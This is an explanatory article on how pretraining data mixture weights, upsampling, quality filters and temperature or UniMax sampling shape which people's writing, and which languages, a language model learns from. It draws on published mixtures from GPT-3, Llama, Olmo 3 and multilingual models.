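# Data mixture weights in language model pretraining and the representation of human values

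## What a mixture weight is and how it differs from text volume

A mixture weight is the share of a language model's training text that its developers draw from one source, such as Wikipedia, a collection of computer code, or everything in Swahili. Developers often choose weights that differ widely from each source's share of the text they hold, usually because some mixtures yield models that do better on tests of knowledge, mathematics or programming. But the people who wrote the text differ in language, country and opinion, and the weights also determine how much of each group's writing a model learns from. This raises the question of whether developers could, and should, set the weights so that a model's values represent people better. Answering it requires a clear definition of "the amount of text", which is harder to define than it sounds.

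### Learning by prediction

Given the preceding text, a large language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is typically a word or part of a word, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) explain in *The FineWeb Datasets*, and a separate program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model makes these predictions at each position in trillions of tokens of text. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

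The loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The loss does not distinguish true sentences from false ones or kind sentences from cruel ones. A model lowers its loss by predicting whatever its training text tends to contain, so the make-up of that text matters.

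Pretraining is one of several training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of them for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data. The main pretraining run used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining, the next stage, used another 100 billion. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model has trained on, describes midtraining as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture while the size of each adjustment to the model shrinks. After a short extra stage on long documents, the result was a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant using demonstrations of good answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards.

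### Weights, upsampling and epochs

A domain is a group of training documents that gets one weight. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, use the word for anything from a whole source, such as a code repository, to a single topic within a source, and a language can be a domain too. Write $w_i$ for the weight of domain $i$. The weights are never negative and they sum to one. If $P_i$ is the distribution that picks a text at random from domain $i$, then training draws its text from

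$$P_w = \sum_i w_i P_i$$

which is the form that *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) gives it. In words: choose a domain with probability $w_i$, then choose a text within it.

The average loss over this mixture is the weighted sum of the average losses on the domains, $L_w = \sum_i w_i L_i$. The weights therefore work as exchange rates between errors. If one domain has a weight of 60% and another 10%, a change to the parameters that lowers the loss on the large domain by 0.01 is worth making unless it raises the loss on the small one by more than 0.06. (Domains also help each other, since a model that learns English grammar from news can use it on novels, so a weight is not a measure of influence.)

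Two further quantities say what a weight does to the text behind it. Let $N_i$ be the number of tokens in domain $i$, $N$ the number in all domains together, and $R$ the length of the training run in tokens. The upsampling factor compares the weight with the domain's share of the collected text:

$$u_i = \frac{w_i}{N_i / N}$$

A factor above one means upsampling and a factor below one means downsampling. The number of epochs, or full passes over the domain's text, is

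$$e_i = \frac{w_i R}{N_i}$$

Suppose a developer has three sources of 900, 90 and 10 billion tokens, plans to train a model on 500 billion tokens, and gives the sources weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, respectively.

| Source | Share of collected text | Weight | Tokens drawn | Upsampling factor | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 billion tokens | 90% | 60% | 300 billion | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 90 billion tokens | 9% | 30% | 150 billion | 3.3 | 1.67 |
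| 10 billion tokens | 1% | 10% | 50 billion | 10 | 5 |

The largest source still supplies most of the training tokens, but training uses only a third of its text and goes through the smallest source five times. Each token in the smallest source therefore counts fifteen times as much as a token in the largest. Under proportional sampling, where each weight equals the domain's share of the collected text, the weights would be 90, 9 and 1%, all three factors would be one, and each source would get half an epoch.

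The number of epochs depends on the length of the run, but the upsampling factor does not. If the run doubles to a trillion tokens, the smallest source gets ten passes at the same weight. This matters because a model gains less and less from text it has already seen. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, cite earlier work in which up to about four passes helped as much as fresh text, with diminishing returns after that. They then mixed a small set of good Wikipedia articles (117 million tokens) with a large web collection and looked for the best weights in a trial run one sixteenth of the full length. For their largest model, the trial's best weight for the web data was 85 percentage points away from the best weight at full length. When they shrank the sources along with the run, so that the articles repeated as often as they would at full length, the gap fell to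 10 points. Readers therefore need the run length and domain size as well as the weight to work out how often the model saw a source.

### Operations that resemble weighting

*Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which developers collect sources, remove malformed and duplicate documents, filter out low-quality ones, and assign sampling weights last.

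Filtering gives each document a weight of zero or one, and it can change the data far more than any later adjustment to the weights. For Olmo 3, rules about spam, length, odd symbols and language cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion. One rule kept only English, which in effect gave web pages in every other language a weight of zero. A domain weight is in principle coarser than a filter because it treats all the documents in a group alike, but the difference shrinks as the groups get smaller. Ettinger and colleagues went on to divide their web text into 480 groups, by 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, and giving a group that narrow a weight of zero amounts to filtering it out.

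Deduplication removes copies of a text, which reduces how often it appears in the training data. A press release on a thousand websites has a thousand times the volume it would have on one, and a developer who keeps all the copies upsamples it without deciding to. Some developers remove the copies and then repeat the remaining document a chosen number of times. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web collection, calls this rehydration. It sets the number of repeats by how many near-copies of the document the crawl contained and how well documents with that many copies do in quality filtering.

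Developers can also weight a domain by multiplying its loss instead of changing how often they sample it. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proved that the two methods give the same total loss over a whole dataset if the multiplier equals the upsampling factor. Doubling the loss on a document is then the same as including it twice. The methods differ in real training, which uses small random batches. A rare document with a tenfold loss has a large effect on a few updates, whereas ten ordinary appearances spread that effect over more updates. In a translation experiment with one large and one small language, the variance between batches was 2.25 with multipliers and 0.62 with sampling. The model learned the small language faster with sampling but also overfitted it more readily.

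The weights can also change during the run. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, call a fixed vector of weights static mixing and a changing one dynamic mixing. Midtraining is itself a change of mixture, and a domain's average weight over the whole run may reveal little about its effect. A domain that made up half of a 100-billion-token midtraining stage, and did not appear earlier, would have an overall weight of about 0.8% in a 6-trillion-token run. Yet the Olmo 3 team held back question-and-answer data for the late stages partly because it has an outsized effect on test results.

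### Where the volume comes from

Proportional sampling copies text volumes that result from earlier decisions, beginning with the crawl. It still looks as if no decision was made, and some papers, *Olmix* among them, call it the natural distribution.

Most web text for training comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) points out that the web cannot be fully listed at any moment, and that the archive's coverage is neither complete nor uniform. The archive's crawler can fetch only a limited number of pages, so it must choose among addresses. According to Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, a study from the foundation that runs the archive, the crawler chooses mainly by harmonic centrality, a score that is high for websites that the rest of the web can reach in few links. The volume of text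 a site contributes therefore depends partly on how well linked the site is. In simulations, fetching the most central sites first yielded roughly half as many top-level domains (endings such as .org, or a country's .in) as fetching in random order.

Next, a program has to extract the text from each page's code. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three widely used extraction programs on the same pages, applied the same filters to each output, and got 193, 135 and 124 billion tokens. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one program, only 39% passed with more than one.

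Deduplication changes the totals further, and it affects some sources much more than others. In Olmo 3 it removed 75% of the remaining web documents but 2.3% of the academic PDFs, which reduced the ratio from about 240 web documents per PDF to about 62. The totals also depend on how widely developers search for duplicates. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) reports that developers mostly deduplicate within each source, so a text that appears in two sources stays in both, whereas deduplicating across sources removes it from one of them. When Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies across all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots, 4 trillion tokens remained, compared with 20 trillion when they deduplicated each snapshot separately. They preferred the larger set because models trained on it scored better on benchmarks.

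If stricter deduplication shrank the 900-billion-token source in the three-source example by that factor, to 180 billion, the shares of collected text would be 64, 32 and 4%. The same weights of 60, 30 and 10% would then give upsampling factors of 0.93, 0.93 and 2.8. The mixture, which had looked heavily tilted, would be nearly proportional for two of its three sources, even though the developer had not changed the weights and the two smaller sources would get as many epochs as before.

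A source's share of the text also depends on the unit of measurement. Academic PDFs are about 10% of the Olmo 3 collection by tokens but 1% by documents. Comparing volume across languages is harder, because the same content takes up different amounts of space. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, compared translations and found that a gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English. Counting tokens instead does not help, since tokenizers split some languages much more finely than others. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that Shan, a language of Myanmar, takes 19 times as many tokens as English on the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Newer tokenizers have narrowed such gaps but not closed them. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, measured six current tokenizers and found that a Hindi translation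 of English news takes between 1.34 and 4.56 times as many tokens as the original, depending on the tokenizer. For Odia, another Indian language, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) found a range from 1.43 to 12.93 in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*.

In a 500-billion-token run, a 10% weight for Hindi is 50 billion tokens, which carry as much content as 37 billion tokens of English on one tokenizer and 11 billion on another. Two developers can therefore report the same weight but train on very different amounts of Hindi content. It is an open question whether content is the right thing to count. Arnett and colleagues tested whether size-corrected data shares predict a model's performance in each language better than the reported shares do. The corrected shares predicted better, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

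Proportional sampling is still a reasonable default. It gives every domain the same number of epochs, which keeps the highest epoch count as low as possible and makes it a sound starting point when repetition does harm. But it is a convention for sampling a collection that somebody assembled. A developer who departs from it replaces one set of choices with another, and there is no special reason to think the original choices reflect what people have written, let alone what they think.

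### What counts as a model's values

Studies of a model's values measure its outputs. The most common method is to ask the model questions from an opinion survey and compare its answers with those of human respondents. Many researchers use the World Values Survey because its results by country let them calculate how far a model's answers are from those of Nigerians or Swedes, for example. The survey has asked people in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics and trust since 1981. Other researchers give the model a situation in which two considerations conflict, such as loyalty to a friend and honesty towards an employer, and record which course of action it picks.

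Either way, the result is an expressed value, which can shift with the wording of a question, the order of the options or the language. A model's answer on a questionnaire may also differ from what it writes when a user asks it for advice. Representativeness therefore means a stated match between a model's expressed values and those of a named population. A claim of representativeness is meaningless unless it names the population, because a model that moves closer to the average Swede will often move away from the average Nigerian.

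## Upsampling Wikipedia, books and code

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, lists the size and weight of each source in the training data. The model trained on 300 billion tokens from five sources. The shares and upsampling factors in this table follow from the published sizes and weights.

| Source | Tokens | Share of collected text | Weight | Upsampling factor | Epochs |
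|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 3.8% | 22% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2.4% | 8% | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia (English) | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 5.0 | 3.4 |

WebText2 contains web pages that Reddit users linked to, and each of its tokens had about eight times the weight of a token from the filtered crawl. (Its published epoch count looks too low, since 22% of 300 billion tokens would be about 3.5 passes over 19 billion.) The two book collections got equal weight, but Books2 is more than four times the size of Books1. OpenAI therefore upsampled Books1 and downsampled Books2 as much as it did the crawl, so the model saw less than half of Books2.

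OpenAI said it sampled some datasets more often because it viewed them as higher quality, and that it accepted a small amount of overfitting in return. It did not explain what made Books1 better than Books2.

### From Wikipedia and books to mathematics and code

DeepMind chose the data weights for its model Gopher partly by experiment. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the developers fixed Wikipedia at 2%, enough for one full epoch, and code at 3%, because they wanted the model to learn mainly from text but see some code. They then tried seven combinations of the other sources, compared the loss on four sets of test text, and chose a combination with about 30% books. One test set consists of Wikipedia articles and another of passages from novels, which presumably favoured mixtures rich in edited prose. DeepMind's later model Chinchilla was also trained on 30% books. *Training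 Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports 0.75 epochs of books, 3.4 of Wikipedia and only 0.13 of code.

Meta's first LLaMA model also favoured Wikipedia and books over code. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports a weight of 4.5% for each of the three. Over 1.4 trillion tokens, that came to 2.45 passes over Wikipedia, 2.23 over the books and 0.64 over the code, which implies upsampling factors of roughly 2.2, 2.0 and 0.6. Wikipedia also influenced the main Common Crawl source, which made up 67% of the mixture. Meta trained a classifier to recognise pages that Wikipedia editors had cited as references, and discarded pages from this source that did not resemble them.

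A year later Meta gave much more weight to code. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a final mixture of roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. These categories describe content rather than source, so they do not show how much weight Wikipedia or books received. Meta also sorted its web text by the kind of information in it and downsampled kinds it considered over-represented, such as arts and entertainment. In practice, its standard for the right proportions was model performance. It trained small models on candidate mixtures to predict how a large model would perform, then trained a larger model on the most promising mixture and tested it on benchmarks.

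Olmo 3 is easier to analyse because its developers published the collected text as well as the mixture. They set the weights with Olmix, a method that relies on proxy models.

| Source in Olmo 3 pretraining | Share of collected text | Weight | Upsampling factor | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 87% | 76% | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 10% | 14% | 1.3 | 0.83 |
| Code from GitHub | 1.5% | 6.9% | 4.7 | 3.0 |
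| Mathematical web pages | 0.37% | 2.6% | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Papers with LaTeX source | 0.23% | 0.86% | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 1.1 | 0.68 |

Wikipedia had a weight of 3% in GPT-3. In Olmo 3 it has 0.04%, about its share of the collected text, and the training run did not complete one full pass over it. Books are not a separate source. Olmo 3 instead upsampled mathematics and code, and within the web pages it shifted weight strongly towards science, technology and software. Wikipedia's weight is lower partly because training runs have grown about twentyfold since GPT-3 but Wikipedia has not, so a 3% weight in the Olmo 3 run would have meant 48 passes over the same articles.

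The midtraining mixture is further from the web's proportions. About 20% of it is code, 19% mathematics, 14% questions and answers, and 14% instructions and worked-out reasoning. Web pages and PDFs make up the remaining third. Wikipedia appears as reading-comprehension questions that a language model wrote about its passages, which make up 3% of the mixture. Another 5.9% is multiple-choice questions that a model made from Reddit discussions on academic subjects. Ettinger and colleagues label more than half of the mixture as synthetic, which usually means that a model wrote or rewrote it, so it is harder to say whose writing is given more weight.

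### Who publishes weights in 2026

Several smaller developers still publish their mixtures. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares three open mixtures and finds 12% code in SmolLM3, 7.1% in Olmo 3 and 6.1% in Marin. Mathematics makes up between 1.3% and 3.4% of each. In the training plan in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), web text falls from 70% in the first stage to 26% in the second and about 10% in the last, while code rises from 8.6% to 18.8% and then drops to 7.7%. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a mixture with about 15% code and 7.2% German. The developers call German intentionally over-represented, because the NVIDIA recipe they started from has 5% for all non-English languages combined. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model for mathematics and search whose developers adjusted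 the mixture using a small proxy model's training loss and its results on knowledge, code and mathematics.

Such figures are mostly unavailable for the most widely used models. Feng, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Maximize Your Data's Potential*, listed OpenAI among the developers that do not disclose their blends. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, ranks proprietary models, which include GPT, Claude and Gemini, as the least transparent. It adds that developers who release a model's parameters do not necessarily release its data. The Chinese models Qwen3.8 and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, for example, have public parameters but undisclosed training data. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) uses six hypothetical mixtures to estimate how often each model was trained on certain tokens, because the actual mixtures are undisclosed. Alibaba has not even stated how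 many tokens it trained Qwen3.8 on.

### The evidence that upsampling works

OpenAI justified its weights by quality, without defining it. Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024) give a more specific reason in *Does your data spark joy?*: small specialised sources contain more information per token than general web text. They also gave code 22% of their basic mixture, because in initial experiments a share of about 20% had improved programming and reasoning without harming language abilities. They mention those experiments in one sentence and give no numbers, so the experiments are weak evidence for the common belief that training on code improves reasoning.

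In their main experiment, which is much better documented, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and changed the mixture near the end. They dropped the large, lightly filtered part of Common Crawl, which had made up 34% of the original mixture. They raised specialised sources from 7% to 35% and code from 22% to 35%, and filled the rest with better-filtered web text. The table gives scores by how much of the training run used the new mixture. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, GSM8K of school mathematics problems and HumanEval of programming tasks.

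| Share of training on the new mixture | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 35.7 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 42.6 | 41.8 |
| GSM8K | 14.7 | 17.0 | 20.5 | 23.0 | 24.6 |
| HumanEval | 17.2 | 18.5 | 20.4 | 23.4 | 24.2 |
| Average over a wider set of tasks | 35.4 | 37.6 | 38.5 | 39.3 | 38.9 |

Mathematics and programming scores kept improving as the new mixture's share of the training run rose to 30%, but MMLU peaked at 10% and the wider average at 20%. Only language understanding got worse throughout, by about a point. Blakeney and colleagues concluded that a share of 10 to 20% is best and advised against using the new mixture for the whole run.

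They then repeated the 10% run without the mathematical sources. MMLU fell to 29.7, below its score with no upsampling and not far above the 25 expected from guessing on four-option questions. Reading comprehension dropped from 43 to 26. They infer that the mathematical sources account for most of the model's mathematical knowledge and reasoning. The large drop in reading comprehension is odd, though. Perhaps those sources also contained a lot of text in the format benchmarks use, a question followed by a short answer.

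The benefit may also shrink as models grow. Meta ended the training of two Llama 3 models with practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores rose by 24% on one and 6.4% on the other, but the 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. Meta's explanation was that the larger model already reasoned well enough not to need such examples.

Feng and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, compared upsampling with proportional sampling by training three models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. The first used proportional sampling. The second weighted each source by its quality and how many times it could usefully be repeated, with all the text in random order. The third used the same overall weights but split training into two phases, with most of the mathematics and other highly rated text in the second. Their average scores were 45.2,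 51.1 and 52.9, respectively. The paper reports the two-phase model's relative gains as 17% over proportional sampling and 3.4% over random order. The weights account for about three quarters of the total 7.7-point improvement, and the ordering accounts for the rest.

The improvement was very uneven across tasks. Compared with proportional sampling, the two-phase model gained 21 points on GSM8K and 13 on programming, but only 6.5 on MMLU and 4 on commonsense and reading tasks. The best length for the second phase was 40% of training, twice the upper limit that Blakeney and colleagues recommend. The results probably differ because Feng and colleagues used a different mixture in their second phase. It had 20% code, compared with 35% in Blakeney and colleagues' mixture, and kept some text from every category, so it may have been safer to use for longer. Feng and colleagues also scaled their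 recipe up to 15 trillion tokens, where it scored 59.8, but they report no proportional baseline at that length, so the 17% advantage has been shown only for shorter runs.

The two-phase run also reduced the share of text in nine languages other than English, which made up 15% of the collection but only about 4.5% of the run. Every benchmark in the study is in English or a programming language, so this cut could not lower the model's scores, and it freed tokens for text that helps on the benchmarks. Proportional sampling might have had a smaller disadvantage if the benchmarks had included questions in Japanese or Portuguese.

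To rate the quality of a source in the same study, Feng and colleagues continued training a model on a mixture that was two-thirds that source and measured its benchmark scores. Books scored 44.3, level with academic papers and the second of five tiers of web text. Wikipedia, mathematics and code, tested together, scored 45.7. NVIDIA therefore rated books as medium quality and gave them slightly less weight than their volume. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes a model family trained with the same approach. Sources of equal quality get similar weights, better ones get more, and the mixture changes after 60% and 80% of training and again for the last 380 billion tokens. Quality has come to mean raising scores on chosen tests, which is easier to check than OpenAI's judgement was, but the weights then reflect only what those tests measure.

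### Whose writing gains weight

Upsampling a source gives its writers more influence per word, and the people who write the favoured sources are not a cross-section of the public. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) summarises research on who they are. Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately male and urban, and a small number of them have written most of its content. Books3, a collection of pirated e-books that several developers used, contains mostly American and British authors, many of them writers of romance, mystery and children's books. The paper also examines OpenWebText, an open copy of WebText, the Reddit-linked dataset that preceded GPT-3's WebText2. One per cent of its websites supply 75% of its documents, and British and American news organisations lead the list. Reddit's users, who chose the links, were 71% men in 2016, and 59%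 were under 30. OpenAI gave WebText2 the largest upsampling factor in GPT-3.

More recent mixtures mainly give extra weight to the work of programmers and people who write about mathematics. The extra weight on code probably has a different effect, because programs contain little about religion, family or politics. Upsampling code reduces the share of text that discusses these subjects more than it adds programmers' opinions.

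OpenAI also used the favoured sources to filter the web crawl for GPT-3. The filter scored each page by its resemblance to reference collections that OpenAI considered high-quality. OpenAI's preference for these sources therefore affected both the selection of web pages and the mixture weights.

Gururangan and colleagues studied whose writing such a filter scores highly. They rebuilt it as a classifier that separates Wikipedia, Books3 and OpenWebText from random web pages, and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suit this test because they are the same kind of writing from many places, and census data are available for those places. In a regression on 968 schools, articles scored higher if the school was larger or public, or if its area was more urban or had more educated residents or more expensive homes.

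Each of these effects is modest. Doubling local home values, for example, raises the average score by one percentage point on a 0 to 100 scale. Combined, the effects are larger. By the published coefficients, a school in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000 would score 12 to 13 points higher than an equally large school in a wholly rural county where 15% have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. But all the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

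In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the question to the web at large. They found 10.3 million English-language websites with a page describing their owners, and extracted the topic, the country and, for individuals, the occupation. Then they ran ten filters from published models on a sample page from each site. For the filters that give scores, they looked at which pages would be lost if a developer removed the lowest-scoring tenth, and which would remain if only the highest-scoring tenth were kept. A filter that treated all groups alike would remove about 10% of each group's pages in the first case and keep about 10% in the second. Their version of the GPT-3 filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of real estate agents' pages. It kept 38% of news correspondents' pages and 34% of historians' pages.

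Location mattered most for the filters that detect English. One widely used language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, even though all the pages had already passed another English test. Some of the pages mixed languages, and others contained names that the detector did not classify as English. Asian pages still scored lowest on all the language detectors after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length.

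### Whether quality is a pretext

A developer can reply that quality may correlate with demography without being a pretext for favouring some groups. A wealthy school can afford a journalism teacher and time for editing. Its articles may be better, in which case a judge who knew nothing about the school would prefer them too. Both studies partly support this reply. Lucy and colleagues found that the topic of a page often affected its quality score more than who wrote it or where. A country's scores had no significant relationship with its GDP, and the prestige of an occupation had only a small one with its scores. Nearly all the filters scored individuals above organisations, although the researchers had expected the opposite. In the school newspapers, an opinion article about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above one about food, a far larger gap than any demographic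 one. The regression on demographics does not control for topic, so some of the apparent effect of wealth or city life may come from what students choose to write about.

The reply is weaker as a defence of the GPT-3 filter, because the filter's scores did not match other measures of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between its scores for factually reliable and unreliable news outlets. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, its scores correlated at only 0.12 with the examiners' grades and depended much more on which question the student had answered. It scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction. The filter seems to have measured resemblance to news, encyclopedias and popular prose. That resemblance is reasonable to want in training data, but a school newspaper can lack it and still be accurate and well written.

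Developers have a better defence in benchmark results, which can show that a weight or filter produces a more capable model. However, this only answers criticism of their motives. Even if text from rural schools scores lower for innocent reasons, a model still learns less from it, and anyone who cares about representation has to deal with that effect.

The size of the effect today is unclear because developers have changed what they compare web pages with. Olmo 3's developers trained its quality classifier on instructions with model answers, explanations written on Reddit and conversations with chatbots. In their example of how they use its scores, they discard the bottom 40% of web text and repeat the top 5% seven times. The filters in both demographic studies are older and mostly use Wikipedia, books or news as examples of good writing, so the studies' figures for home inspectors and rural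 schools may not hold for a classifier that gives high scores to text resembling a helpful answer.

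## Temperature sampling across languages

The amount of text varies far more across languages than across books, code and Wikipedia. In mC4, a multilingual web collection, English has about 92,000 times as many characters as Yoruba, a West African language (Chung, Constant and colleagues, *UniMax*, 2023). If languages were sampled in proportion to their volume, a model would train on almost no Yoruba. Developers of multilingual models therefore upsample languages with little text, called low-resource languages. The standard method is temperature sampling, which uses a single formula to shrink the gaps between languages.

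### The formula and the temperatures in use

If $p_l$ is the share of the collected text in language $l$, temperature sampling gives that language the weight

$$q_l = \frac{p_l^{1/\tau}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/\tau}}$$

where τ is the sampling temperature. At τ = 1 the weights are proportional to volume, and at a very large τ they are all equal. The table applies the formula to three languages that have 90, 9 and 1% of the text.

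| Temperature | Largest language | Middle language | Smallest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.43 | 80% | 16% | 3% |
| 2 | 70% | 22% | 7% |
| 3.33 | 57% | 28% | 15% |
| Very large | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The denominator is the same for every language, so the ratio between two languages' weights is the ratio between their text volumes raised to the power 1/τ. At τ = 1.43, a tenfold gap in text becomes fivefold and a thousandfold gap becomes 125-fold. At τ = 3.33, the same gaps become twofold and eightfold. The formula therefore shrinks larger gaps by a larger factor.

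The survey by Chen and colleagues lists the temperatures of eight multilingual models, most of which classify or retrieve text and none of which is a chatbot. Google's mBERT used 1.43, while Meta's XLM-R and Google's mT5 used 3.33. These values are the reciprocals of 0.7 and 0.3, because many papers report the exponent 1/τ instead of the temperature τ. *mmBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025) uses the letter τ for the exponent, so its "τ of 0.3" is a temperature of 3.33.

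Their model, mmBERT, was trained in stages, with the temperature rising from 1.43 to 2 to 3.33 as the number of languages grew from 60 to 110 to 1,833. The last stage used only about 100 billion of the 3 trillion training tokens. Marone and colleagues reasoned that low-resource languages have less text, and of lower quality, so they should be added late, when the model can learn them in a few passes by building on related languages. For example, a model already trained on Icelandic should learn Faroese quickly. They report that including the extra languages in the last stage roughly doubled performance on them.

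However, the timing may contribute little to the gain. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche et al., 2025) compared four schedules for training models with 3 billion parameters. One included all the languages from the start, as the open multilingual model Apertus did. The others began with English, with four major languages, or with English followed by the other three major languages. The average loss on the remaining languages ended at about the same level under all four schedules.

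A temperature above one can also leave the mixture mostly English. Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *Equity with Efficiency*, trained models on English and ten other languages used in Southeast Asia. English made up 94.3% of the words in their collection, and they chose τ = 1.21 because it brought English to 89.7%, its share in the training data for Meta's Llama 2. Chinese gained most of the share that English lost, rising from 4.5 to 7.2%. The other nine languages together rose from 1.2 to 3.1%, and Lao made up one sentence in every 10,000.

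### UniMax and the cap on repeats

One number has to do two jobs in temperature sampling. It sets the balance among the large languages and also determines how often the model rereads the smallest ones. With mT5's temperature and a budget of a trillion tokens, Chung and colleagues calculate, training would pass through the smallest languages more than 100 times. They designed UniMax to be as close to equal weights as possible without exceeding a fixed number of epochs in any language. It works as follows:

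1. Fix the total amount of training text and the maximum number of epochs, and sort the languages from least text to most.
2. Starting with the smallest language, divide the remaining budget equally among all the languages that do not yet have an allocation.
3. If the equal share exceeds what the language can supply within the maximum number of epochs, allocate only what it can supply. Otherwise, allocate the equal share.
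4. Subtract the allocation from the budget and move to the next language, so that the larger languages share whatever the smaller ones could not use.

Suppose the three languages in the table have 900, 90 and 10 billion tokens, the run is 500 billion tokens long, and the cap is four epochs. An equal share would be 167 billion tokens, but the smallest language can supply only 40 billion. The other two split the remaining 460 billion equally, since each can supply 230 billion. The weights are 46%, 46% and 8%.

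These weights depend on the length of the run, which is not part of the temperature formula. If the run doubles to a trillion tokens, the middle language reaches its cap too, and the weights become 60, 36 and 4%. With the original run length and a cap of one epoch, they would be 80, 18 and 2%. The more caps bind, the closer UniMax comes to proportional sampling.

The cap can also give the smallest languages a smaller share than temperature sampling would. For a trillion-token run on an updated version of mC4, UniMax with a cap of one epoch gives the 21 largest languages, from English to Greek, 3.2% each. Yoruba gets 0.01%, compared with 0.24% with temperature sampling at τ = 3.33.

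Chung and colleagues compared the methods by training models of three sizes and testing them on questions that native speakers had written in nine languages. The table gives scores for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

| Sampling method | English | Russian | Swahili | Bengali | Average of nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 79.1 | 82.9 | 85.2 | 83.8 | 82.2 |
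| Temperature, τ = 3.33 | 77.8 | 81.3 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 84.0 |
| UniMax | 78.1 | 81.0 | 86.6 | 89.5 | 84.4 |

UniMax cut English from about 48% of training to about 1%, but the English score fell by only one point. Chung and colleagues attribute this to what the model learned from other languages. They also trained each model further on questions in all nine languages before the test, which probably hid some of the difference. UniMax beat temperature sampling by only 0.4 points for this model and 1.3 for the smallest. Its benefit should grow with scale, since only the larger models clearly overfitted Yoruba text that was repeated many times in training.

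At least one widely used family of models has adopted a variant of UniMax. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes increasing the amount of multilingual text and handling the imbalance between languages with a strategy "inspired by" UniMax. It does not give the resulting weights, so outsiders cannot tell how close to equal they are.

### The curse of multilinguality

Giving some languages more weight leaves less for others. Adding languages to a model of fixed size can also make it worse at each of them, a finding researchers call the "curse of multilinguality". *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (Gamayun Team, 2025), which describes a small model for twelve languages with a focus on Russian, compares two models with 750 million parameters, one trained on English Wikipedia and the other on English plus three other languages. Both were trained on the same amount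 of English, but the multilingual model predicted English less well.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the effect on a much larger scale, in a study of 774 training runs with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They fitted a formula for the loss on a language when a model with $N$ parameters learns $K$ languages from $D$ tokens of each:

$$L = L_\infty + A\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

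The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the text in each language grows. The exponents φ and ψ describe how adding languages affects the loss. The fitted value of φ was 0.11, so a model needs to be larger to cover more languages. The fitted value of ψ was −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own because the model also learns from the others.

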